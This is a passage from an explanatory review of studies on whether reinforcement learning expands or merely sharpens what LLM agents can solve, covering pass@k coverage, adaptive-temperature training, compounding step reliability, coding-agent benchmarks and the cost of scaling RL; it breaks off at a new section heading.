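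The tax can be positive even when post-training lets a model solve far more tasks. Suppose a base model solves half of all tasks with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@2 is 0.375, so its S(2) is 0.125 / 0.75, or about 0.17. Suppose the post-trained model solves 90 percent of all tasks every time and never solves the others. It gains nothing from a second attempt, so its S(2) is zero and the tax is about 0.17. The base model can solve at most half of the tasks, however many attempts it gets.

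On BFCL, the tax was positive for Gemma-4-12B even though the post-trained model solved 74 percent of the tasks within 128 attempts and the base model solved 47 percent. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax can be positive either because a model loses coverage or because it succeeds sooner. Only lost coverage is relevant to whether training removes abilities, so the coverage figures are better evidence here than the tax.

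A developer could use the tax to decide whether a base model is worth running many times. A few attempts are enough to estimate it, since the tax at 8 attempts on half of the tasks closely predicted how the models ranked at 32 attempts on the other half.

### Reinforcement learning on a single game

The 14 pairs can't show what reinforcement learning did, because post-training includes much else. Oh and colleagues therefore trained their own agents, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Zhai and colleagues had also used. Each agent learned one of two games. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target in a six-by-six grid. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a slippery grid, and a fifth of all moves go sideways. Each attempt lasted at most five turns, with up to two moves per turn.

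Each run had 200 steps with 128 attempts per step. The researchers then tested the agents on 64 new tasks with 128 attempts each and averaged the results over five runs.

| Agent | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@128 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| PPO, adaptive temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
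| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, adaptive temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

Ordinary PPO and GRPO greatly improved accuracy on the first attempt but lowered coverage by 11 to 22 points. For PPO, the 95 percent confidence intervals across the five runs lie entirely below the starting model's coverage in both games. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning alone can sharpen an agent that acts over several turns.

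The starting model's wide coverage may not reflect strategies worth keeping. A player that moves at random in four directions has a 1 in 256 chance of finding a particular four-move solution on each attempt, and about a 39 percent chance of finding it at least once in 128 attempts. In FrozenLake, the ice can also carry an agent to the goal by accident. These solutions are valid, unlike a correct number reached by bad reasoning, but a model can find them without knowing how to play. Some of the coverage lost after reinforcement learning may therefore only reflect less random play.

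The adaptive temperature was the remedy that Oh and colleagues propose. Raising the temperature of a finished model usually increased its coverage at larger k but did not improve accuracy on the first attempt, and the post-trained Gemma-4-31B hardly responded at all. They therefore changed the temperature during training, separately for each task. The method keeps a running count of successes and failures on the task, with recent attempts counting more, and uses it to estimate the current success rate p. It then samples the next group of attempts at temperature

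τ^((0.5 − p) / 0.5)

where τ sets how far the temperature can move and 0.5 is the target success rate. With τ = 1.5, a task with an estimated success rate of 10 percent gets a temperature of 1.38, and one with a rate of 90 percent gets 0.72. In most of the runs, the target began at 0.25 and rose to 0.5, with a matching change to the formula. The estimate also includes some randomness, so that a few early failures don't fix the temperature for good.

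If the higher temperature makes success on a hard task more common, more groups contain a success to learn from. In the PPO runs, the method reduced the number of tasks with no successes, although more randomness can also ruin attempts that would have worked.

Adaptive temperature improved both accuracy and coverage in all four comparisons, which shows that some of the usual loss of coverage is avoidable. For PPO, however, the confidence intervals for coverage with and without adaptive temperature overlap. Coverage also remained below that of the starting model in every case, so the method did not produce expansion.

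### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The experiments differ in many ways, but the runs on games rule out several explanations.

| | Search agent | 14 model pairs | Game agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Zhai and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Training compared | One GRPO run | Full post-training | Five runs per method |
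| Attempts per task | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Change in pass@1 | −3 points (bridge) | Mostly up | +16 to +37 points |
| Change in coverage | +4 points (bridge) | −32 to +38 points | −11 to −22 points |

(The figures for game agents are for training without adaptive temperature.)

The harness, the disabled thinking mode and the mixture of post-training stages could all distort the comparison of the 14 pairs, but they can't explain the losses in the games, where the same starting model underwent only reinforcement learning. The choice of starting model also can't explain why the game and search results disagree, because the search agent began from the same model.

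The smaller number of attempts is also an unlikely cause. On bridge questions, the starting search agent was less than 1 point behind the GRPO agent at 4 attempts, 1.5 points behind at 16, and 4 points behind at 64. This gap should have been shrinking if the starting agent was going to overtake the GRPO agent just beyond 64 attempts.

Chance could explain much of it. A split of five questions to one is weak evidence, while the game results come from repeated runs and involve much larger changes.

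Weak training is another plausible cause. The search agent's accuracy on bridge questions had not improved after 1,000 steps, so training had barely begun to make it more reliable. It had made about 16,000 attempts, compared with 25,600 in a run on one of the games. It also trained with a KL penalty, which the game agents did not have, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. All three factors would tend to keep the agent close to its starting model. If sharpening reduces coverage, an agent that has hardly been sharpened should have lost little. A longer search run that raised accuracy substantially would show whether the extra coverage remains.

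The effect of post-training also depends on the type of task. The clearest evidence is one of the 14 pairs, the Qwen2.5-7B base model and its post-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Post-training raised coverage within 128 attempts from 22 to 60 percent on BFCL, but lowered it from 71 to 57 percent on WebShop and from 89 to 75 percent on ACEBench. The same training therefore looks like expansion on one benchmark and sharpening on the other two.

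BFCL requires exact calls over a long series of requests, and a base model may rarely get all of them right even with a harness. Oh and colleagues also sampled BFCL at temperature 0.4 and the other two benchmarks at 0.7, because the models wrote fewer readable tool calls at the higher setting. A low temperature makes rare successes even less likely, which would reduce a base model's coverage most.

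But the task can't be the whole explanation. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found trained agents ahead at every k tested on four benchmarks. One of these was FrozenLake, where the agents trained by Oh and colleagues lost coverage.

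## How can reliable small steps make long tasks newly solvable?

Experiments on FrozenLake have produced opposite results, perhaps partly because the attempts differed in length. Oh and colleagues capped each attempt at ten moves, while Zhu and colleagues allowed 70 turns. On a long task, an agent has to get many steps right in a row, so a small change in the reliability of each step can decide whether it ever finishes.

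### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task takes n steps, one mistake ruins the attempt, and the agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of success is then

success = q^n

The table shows what happens if training raises q from 0.95 to 0.99.

| Steps | Before training, 1 attempt | Before training, 128 attempts | After training, 1 attempt | After training, 128 attempts |
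|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | over 99.9% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 53% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 0.45% | 13% | over 99.9% |

Before training, the agent has a slightly better than even chance of solving the 100-step task at least once in 128 attempts. Researchers who saw it succeed would say it could already solve the task and call the gain from training sharpening. On the 200-step task, they would almost certainly see no success before training, so they would call the gain expansion. But in both cases the agent has learned the same thing, to get four more steps right in every hundred.

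If training raises the success rate of each step from 95 to 99 percent, each step becomes only 1.04 times as likely to go right, but the chance of completing 200 steps rises by a factor of about 3,800. The 200-step task becomes feasible, even though the agent already took each kind of step correctly 95 percent of the time before training.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard. An agent that always gets 95 of 100 steps right and always fails the other five also has an average reliability of 0.95, but it never finishes the task, however many attempts it gets. Only improvement on those five steps could help. Some real failures look like this, such as the problems on which Yang's trained models kept giving the same wrong answer.

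The formula also holds only if every mistake is fatal, which is often not the case for agents. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and fix the bug. If an agent makes a mistake at 5 percent of steps but repairs four out of five, only 1 percent of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate on the 100-step task is again 37 percent. Learning to repair mistakes can therefore raise the success rate as much as learning to avoid them.

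But repairs take extra turns. If the interaction budget is 100 turns, only attempts with no mistakes can finish, and success falls back to 0.6 percent. If each repair takes two turns, a budget of 120 leaves room for ten repairs, which is nearly always enough because the agent makes five mistakes on average. An agent that has learned to repair mistakes should therefore do better only when it has spare turns, while one that has learned to avoid them should also do better on a tight budget.

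### Gains that depend on spare turns

Zhu and colleagues varied the budget in this way. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mainly with GRPO, in four environments:

- *FrozenLake*, with up to 70 turns. The ice was not slippery, unlike in the version that Oh and colleagues used.
- *DeepCoder-MT*, where the agent submits a program, sees the results of the unit tests and can revise the program, with up to 10 turns.
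- *BFCL*, the function-calling benchmark, with up to 24 turns.
- *InterCode-SQL*, where the agent writes database queries, with up to 10 turns.

With the full budget, the trained agents solved more tasks than their starting models at every number of attempts Zhu and colleagues used, up to 128. The result was the same when they trained with PPO or with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps taken from the same state. It also held for two models outside the Qwen3 family, each tested in one environment, and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of realistic command-line tasks.

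This range of tests makes it unlikely that the result depends on one model or algorithm. But the result covers only 128 attempts, and in Yang's experiments the trained models didn't fall behind until near 200. Zhu and colleagues plot these results without exact values, so it is hard to judge whether the starting models were catching up.

The table uses the exact values reported for eight attempts per task. It shows how many percentage points GRPO added to the share of tasks Qwen3-8B solved at each fraction of the full interaction budget.

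| Environment | 25% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | −2.1 | +9.3 | +15.8 | +19.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | −11.3 | +2.9 | +6.2 | +9.7 |
| BFCL | −1.0 | +4.3 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | −2.8 | +5.6 | +8.1 | +8.6 |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained agent did worse than its starting model in all four environments. The smaller model did worse in three and equally well in the fourth. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible for either agent with so few turns. But a single correct program solves any DeepCoder-MT task, and the trained agent's score fell most there, from 42.8 to 31.5 percent.

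We would expect this pattern from an agent that had learned to repair mistakes, but it could also come from the training conditions. The agent always trained with the full budget, which its prompt stated, so it had no reason to hurry. A programmer who expects to have ten submissions may sensibly use the first few to find out what the tests check.

Zhu and colleagues tested a remedy, and the results support this second explanation. Their method, BudgetMix, keeps the reward the same but gives each group of attempts a random budget of 10 to 100 percent of the full number of turns. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-8B trained this way with GRPO solved 45.5 percent of DeepCoder-MT tasks and beat its starting model in all four environments. With the full budget, it did slightly better than the agent trained the ordinary way. The weakness on tight budgets therefore came from always training with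 the same generous budget, and isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

The limit on moves may explain part of the disagreement over FrozenLake, since an agent with ten moves has little room to correct a wrong one. But Oh and colleagues trained their agents with the same short limit they used in testing, so a sudden drop in the number of moves at test time can't have caused the lost coverage. The slippery ice and the different starting models could also contribute to the disagreement.

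### Are the individual steps better?

If training made every step more reliable, the trained agent should choose better actions in most situations. Zhu and colleagues tested this by placing Qwen3-4B, before and after GRPO, in the same situations. They took half the situations from each version's own trajectories and sampled 16 next actions per version in each situation. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterward. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed.

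The trained agent's actions were better than those it took before training in only 42.8 percent of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8 percent of the DeepCoder-MT situations, and they were slightly worse on average. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.33 while the average score of single actions fell by 0.10. The trained agent tended to do worse early in a trajectory and better toward the end.

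Neither score fully measures how useful a step is. A program that the agent submits to find out why a test fails may score badly and still lead to the solution. In FrozenLake, a longer path that stays away from the holes scores lower than the shortest path, but it may be safer for a player who sometimes makes mistakes. The trained agent may therefore have learned to take steps that score worse individually but help in a long attempt.

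The trained agent recovered better from mistakes that Zhu and colleagues introduced deliberately. In FrozenLake, they forced a random move that took the player farther from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained agent's next action was better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
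| Situations after a mistake where the trained agent's next action was better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Attempts completed after a mistake, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Attempts completed after a mistake, trained agent | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these artificial mistakes are only stand-ins for real ones. An agent that misunderstands a task may not notice the mistakes this causes, while damage done by another model could be easier to spot.

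They also collected 191 BFCL trajectories in which the agent had just made a tool-call error, about half from each version of the agent. The trained agent corrected the error in its next call 41.4 percent of the time, versus 27.2 percent for the starting model. This is better evidence because the agents had made the mistakes themselves.

An improvement of this size can't explain very large gains. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5 percent of steps, and its chance of repairing each one rises from 27.2 to 41.4 percent. Its success rate on a 100-step task then roughly doubles, from 2.5 to 5.1 percent. To reach 37 percent, it would have to repair 80 percent of its mistakes.

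In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on everyday office and computer tasks, first on a stronger model's successful trajectories and then with GRPO. They trained it in several harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex. GRPO made the agent more likely to check its own work and to solve a task after a failed command, but recovering from errors was still the weakest of the abilities they measured.

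The apparent effect of training also depended on the harness. In the benchmark's simple default harness, GRPO raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts from 21.7 to 31.7 percent. The share it solved at least once rose much less, from 52.1 to 55.9 percent, so the main gain was in reliability. In the Codex harness, the share solved at least once rose from 35.4 to 51.5 percent. In that harness, the agent had to learn about the benchmark's tools from written instruction files, so some of this gain probably came from learning to use the harness.

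### Familiar steps in an unlikely sequence

A trained agent could solve new tasks without taking unusual steps if it combined ordinary steps much more reliably. Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of this by calculating how likely the starting model was to produce the trained agent's outputs on Terminal-Bench.

They first looked at single actions. The starting model gave the trained agent's actions an average log-probability of −12.2, compared with −10.3 for its own actions, a difference of about a factor of 7 in probability. The two ranges overlapped heavily, so most of the trained agent's actions were fairly ordinary for the starting model.

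For whole trajectories, they added up the difference over all turns:

log-likelihood ratio = sum over turns of [log π_trained(response) − log π_start(response)]

Each response includes the agent's reasoning as well as its action. The sum was about 228 for the trained agent's successful trajectories, so the trained model was about 10^99 times as likely as the starting model to write exactly that text. The sum was about 26 for the starting model's own successful trajectories. The gap remained large when Zhu and colleagues compared trajectories of similar length.

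They suggest that this could explain why the starting model doesn't catch up even with many attempts, since each step is plausible but the whole sequence is extremely improbable. The reasoning is the same as in the 200-step example, but a likelihood ratio compares the probabilities of one exact text, while the probability of success is the total probability of every text that would solve the task. Suppose training made the agent settle on one of ten equally good phrasings at 99 points in a trajectory. The ratio would be 10^99, but the agent would solve exactly as many tasks as before.

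The average log ratio of 26 for the starting model's own trajectories shows that the ratio reflects more than success. If the starting model solves a task once in 100 attempts, the trained model can make those successes at most 100 times as likely on average, because its probabilities for all successful trajectories can't add up to more than 1. The average log ratio for these successes should therefore be at most log 100, or about 4.6. A value of 26 is possible only if the task is far harder or the attempts came from a different distribution than the one used for scoring.

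The second explanation is more likely. In their evaluations, Zhu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and excluded unlikely tokens, which makes the text more predictable than sampling from the model's full distribution would. If training made predictable text even more probable, the ratio would rise even where the agent's decisions had not changed.

A direct test would stop one of the trained agent's successful trajectories at several points and let the starting model continue many times from each. If the starting model's success rate rose gradually from one point to the next, the difficulty would be in combining many ordinary steps. A sudden rise would point to one decision that the starting model rarely makes.

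### Software agents that nearly succeed

Software tasks show more realistically how small failures add up, because one missing detail can make otherwise good work fail. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks are useful.

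In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent had to change a real code repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce something in a command-line environment. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. For example, an agent that passed 3 of 12 checks and broke nothing earned 0.25.

Training used an algorithm similar to GRPO and made about one pass through the tasks. Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six benchmarks, allowing it one attempt per task.

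| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in real repositories | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to real repositories | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
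| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems that take hours to build | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The improvement across all the benchmarks combined is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a probability below one in 1,000. Some individual results are much weaker. The gain on SWE-Marathon is only four tasks. On DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 26.5 percent when Mehta and colleagues ran it but 31.0 percent on the public leaderboard, so scores can differ by several points without any training.

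The untrained model's failures were often close to success. In its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, it passed a median of 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. In 84 percent of them, it also broke none of the existing behavior that the tests checked.

Small improvements can turn many such failures into successes. If every DeepSWE task had 20 independent requirements, raising the agent's success rate on each requirement from 94.3 to 95.9 percent would raise its success rate on whole tasks from 31.0 to about 43.4 percent.

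To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training. They describe four new habits:

- *Covering every requirement.* One task listed 20 requirements. The untrained agent built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained agent passed all 137.
- *Testing the specification.* On a task about default values in functions, the untrained agent tested only functions without names, which its code already handled. The trained agent started with the specification's own example of a named function.
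- *Protecting what works.* To stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, the untrained agent deleted two components that it should have kept. The trained agent first noted what had to stay.
- *Finding an independent check.* The untrained agent treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional and tested its program on data built from the same assumption. The trained agent chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair as a test.

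None of these habits requires new technical knowledge, and each makes an agent more likely to finish a task that it has mostly solved. But Mehta and colleagues focused on tasks that the trained agent solved and the untrained agent failed, so the trained agent was bound to have done something right that the other did wrong. The researchers don't report how often the untrained agent showed the same habits when it succeeded, or what the trained agent did wrong on tasks that only the untrained agent solved.

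The number of steps is more informative because it covers all the tasks in a benchmark. The median number of steps per attempt fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the trained agents needed many turns to show their advantage, but this agent solved more tasks in fewer steps. This suggests it was avoiding mistakes or wasted work as well as repairing errors.

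We can't tell from the study whether training expanded the set of tasks the model can solve, because it reports only pass@1 from single runs. The model solved 0 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 before training and 5 after, but it may already have been able to solve some of those 5 occasionally. Zero successes in 66 single attempts are compatible with an average success rate of up to 4.4 percent. A model that solved each task 4 percent of the time would solve about 73 percent of them within 32 attempts.

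Better partial results also don't always turn into solved tasks. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool use, scores the individual claims in an agent's answer and counts a task as passed if the score reaches 0.75. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning kept raising the average claim score but did not improve the pass rate. The pass rate stays the same when scores rise only on tasks that remain below the threshold or had already reached it. The paper leaves open whether longer training would have raised the pass rate.

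### Do software agents solve more tasks when they get many attempts?

Most studies that give software agents repeated attempts at a task allow very few. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) give the clearest before-and-after figures in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to fix issues in Python repositories, first with rejection fine-tuning and then with two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage used a longer context and twice as many turns. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues.

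| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second stage of reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The starting model often wrote commands in the wrong format, and rejection fine-tuning was meant to fix this. The most useful comparison is therefore between the second and third rows, whose models also had the same context length. The first stage of reinforcement learning raised pass@10 by 11.6 points, or 58 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance.

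Ten attempts are too few to rule out sharpening, however, because many crossovers come later. In Golubev and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a pass@1 of 22.8 percent but the same pass@10 as their final agent, so a large lead on the first attempt can disappear by the tenth. Before starting the second stage, they also removed the tasks that the agent had never solved. This probably saved computing time, but the agent no longer practiced on the tasks where expansion would have been easiest to see.

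Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents with up to 32 attempts per task in *Agent-RLVR*, using the same starting model and benchmark. When the agent failed a training task, it tried again with hints from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could see the correct solution. Training raised pass@1 from 9.4 to 22.4 percent. With 32 attempts, the trained agent solved 38.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 34.2 percent for a version trained without hints.

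Hints during training therefore seem to have helped the agent solve a wider range of tasks. But Da and colleagues don't report how many tasks the untrained model solved in 32 attempts. It solved 31.0 percent in only ten attempts in Golubev and colleagues' study, which used a different harness, so with 32 it might have come close to the trained agent. The training data also included trajectories written by Claude, so the method was partly distillation.

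*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) comes closer to testing whether improving one step helps with a whole task. Nvidia researchers trained a model to repair code in a single response, with the relevant files already in the prompt, then tested it in OpenHands, a harness where the agent must explore the repository and use tools. Average accuracy rose from 49.8 to 50.8 percent, and pass@4 from 64.2 to 65.0 percent. The gain in pass@4 is only four tasks, so it could easily be chance.

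The strongest claim from a developer that reinforcement learning teaches new strategies concerns Composer 2, a coding agent from the software company Cursor. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in the harness Cursor's customers use. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that average and best-of-K performance both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, interprets this as a sign that the model is "learning new solution paths rather than just concentrating on known ones".

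That conclusion depends on K, which the report does not specify. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10 to 30 percent, its chance of solving the task at least once in eight attempts rises from 57 to 94 percent. Average and best-of-eight performance both improve, even though the model could already solve the task.

Unlike the experiments that lost coverage, Cursor's training never used the same task twice, so the model may have avoided the overtraining that could explain much of the lost coverage in Yue and colleagues' long run. To show that the model also learned to solve new tasks, Cursor would have to give the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning hundreds of attempts at the tasks only the trained model solved, and find that it still failed.

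## What does each answer imply for longer agent training?

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, developers can estimate the gain before training. The trained model's pass@1 can rise toward the share of tasks that the starting model solves in many attempts, and should then level off. The room for improvement can still be large. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 was still more than 40 percentage points below that limit when training ended.

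As the gap closes, more training of the same kind would achieve less and less. Developers would then have to raise the ceiling through better pretraining or distillation from a stronger model, or rely on search, which means running the model many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. But a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts needs 59 attempts at each new task for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

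Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, holds a similar view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed him and two other researchers in September in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese news report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge attributes much of the recent gains to *mid-training*, a stage before reinforcement learning in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He estimates that mid-training takes a model 80 percent of the way to the final checkpoint. He also expects training on any single base model to level off eventually, which is why developers keep making new ones.

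Neither observation is specific to sharpening. The last 20 percent could include tasks the model had never solved before. Millidge also links the leveling off to a conflict between learning new things and keeping old abilities, which could stop progress well before a model reaches the coverage of the model it started from.

### What does more training buy?

Training might also become too expensive long before it reaches any ceiling. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much accuracy improves with more computation. Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised o1's accuracy on AIME problems from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, training would need about 10,000 times as much computation to match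 the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long.

Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their costs. Making it ten times larger raises the total training bill by about 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of the cost of pretraining, but makes the bill 5.5 times larger if it starts at the same cost as pretraining. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had reached the cost of pretraining by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the end of "cheap RL-scaling".

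Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers, and that better algorithms can change the slope. In one much smaller-scale study, an improved method gained more than twice as much accuracy as GRPO for each tenfold increase in computation. If the slope in Ord's charts doubled, the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold.

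This disagreement is about how much compute progress takes, and it has little bearing on where the progress comes from. Ord's curves show pass@1, which would rise in much the same way whether training was sharpening a model or expanding its reach. AIME is also a poor benchmark for finding the limit of what a model can solve, because even small base models solve most of its problems given enough attempts.

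Ord also made a more relevant comparison, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and Sonnet 3.6, its probable starting point. With answers of the same length, the newer model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times as long. Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs explain much of the gain, but adds that they let trained models complete tasks that earlier models could not complete "with any amount of test-time compute". It cites as examples many of the software tasks used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

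That claim is too strong if it includes repeated sampling. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly concern longer reasoning and leave out other uses of computation, such as picking the best of many attempts. An earlier model that gains nothing from longer reasoning might still succeed once in several thousand attempts.

If training mainly teaches models to use long attempts well, users have to pay for a long attempt at every task. Ord regards this as a lasting burden. Epoch AI expects it to shrink, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

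### The supply of tasks

If reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to do, spending more on it should keep producing gains even after the starting model's coverage is used up, as long as developers can find suitable tasks. In January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains were coming from using more computation for reinforcement learning, but they did not separate new abilities from greater reliability.

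Finding such tasks is hard because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that as models write and grade more of the tasks, the tasks must stay diverse and solvable and the rewards must stay reliable. They warn that a model, its task generator and its grader can adapt to one another while independent measures of performance stop improving.

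This takes more compute on long tasks. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes moving from training on answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens to training on attempts of 1 million to 100 million tokens. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, its first success takes about 10 million tokens on average when each attempt uses 10,000, and a billion when each uses a million. Developers therefore have more reason to use partial credit and easier preparatory tasks, which worked on some of the Manufactoria puzzles but not on the hardest family.

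The newsletter called the case for optimism about such long training "far less clear" than the case for training on ordinary mathematics and code. AI systems have since worked productively for much longer. Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) cites an OpenAI system that took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This shows that very long attempts can succeed, but we can't tell from an attempt's length which stage of training made its success possible.

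Better training environments may not speed up AI progress either. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* argued in 2025 that they would probably keep progress on its existing trend, because that trend already depends on a supply of such advances. On this view, company insiders are often excited by a new advance while overall progress stays fairly steady.

### How far can reliability alone go?

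Agents could also keep improving without learning any new kind of step. Setting q^n, the chance of getting n steps right in a row, to one half gives the length of task that an agent completes half the time:

n = log 0.5 / log q

If a single error fails the task, an agent with an error rate of 1 percent per step has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 0.5 percent the length is 138 steps, and at 0.1 percent it is 693. Halving the error rate doubles the task length the agent can manage, with no upper limit unless some step always fails.

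Patel's case for fast progress in AI research relies on abilities of this kind. He attributes current systems' success in mathematics to great persistence and unusual skill at connecting known ideas from neighboring fields. He thinks AI research rewards the same abilities, because developers mostly want to know which methods work and don't need new theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that they could have invented it two years earlier.

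Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. This is a good answer for research with a clear goal and tests that take little compute, but it is weaker when each test requires training a large model, because an agent can then make far fewer attempts.

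In the September conversation, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that new models also keep running into their own weak points, such as poor judgment or an inability to check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. In terms of the formula, some steps are harder than others, and the hardest ones determine how far an agent gets. Millidge considers it unlikely that models will master everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment but still fall short in the real world, because he already sees reinforcement learning generalize in practice.

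### A forecast from repeated attempts

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. If all the recent growth in time horizons came from sharpening a fixed base model, the horizon should have grown much more slowly with eight attempts per task than with one, because earlier models would already have solved many of the longer tasks occasionally.

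In 2025, a contributor to an online forum tried this comparison with METR's data. Between GPT-4 and o1, the eight-attempt horizon seemed to grow slightly more slowly than the one-attempt horizon, though the difference could have been noise. If reinforcement learning alone had produced all the growth since 2023, the contributor would have expected the eight-attempt gain to be barely half the one-attempt gain, but it was larger.

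The result is weak evidence against an explanation based only on sharpening. o1 may have had a better base model than GPT-4, which would raise both horizons. The contributor also used the models that led at one attempt, but a fair trend for eight attempts needs the models that led at eight.

The simple formula for reliable steps shows why such a comparison can't settle the matter. An agent solves a task at least half the time in eight attempts if each attempt succeeds with probability 8.3 percent, because 1 − (1 − 0.083)^8 is about 0.5. The two horizons are then

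one attempt: log 0.5 / log q

eight attempts: log 0.083 / log q

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task independently with probability q, and define its horizon as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The eight-attempt horizon is always about 3.6 times the one-attempt horizon. If q rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the one-attempt horizon grows from 14 to 69 steps and the eight-attempt horizon from 49 to 248, so both become about five times as long. Greater reliability therefore produces the same pattern as a better base model or a set of new skills. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare a model with its own starting checkpoint and use many more than eight attempts.

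A smooth trend can also hide sudden changes in single tasks. 张 reports that Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, described success on one task jumping from 0.5 percent to 90 percent during training. When many tasks jump at different times, their average rises steadily. Whether a jump counts as expansion or sharpening depends on how many attempts the starting model gets, which the average doesn't show.

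### Can early samples bound what a later model will do?

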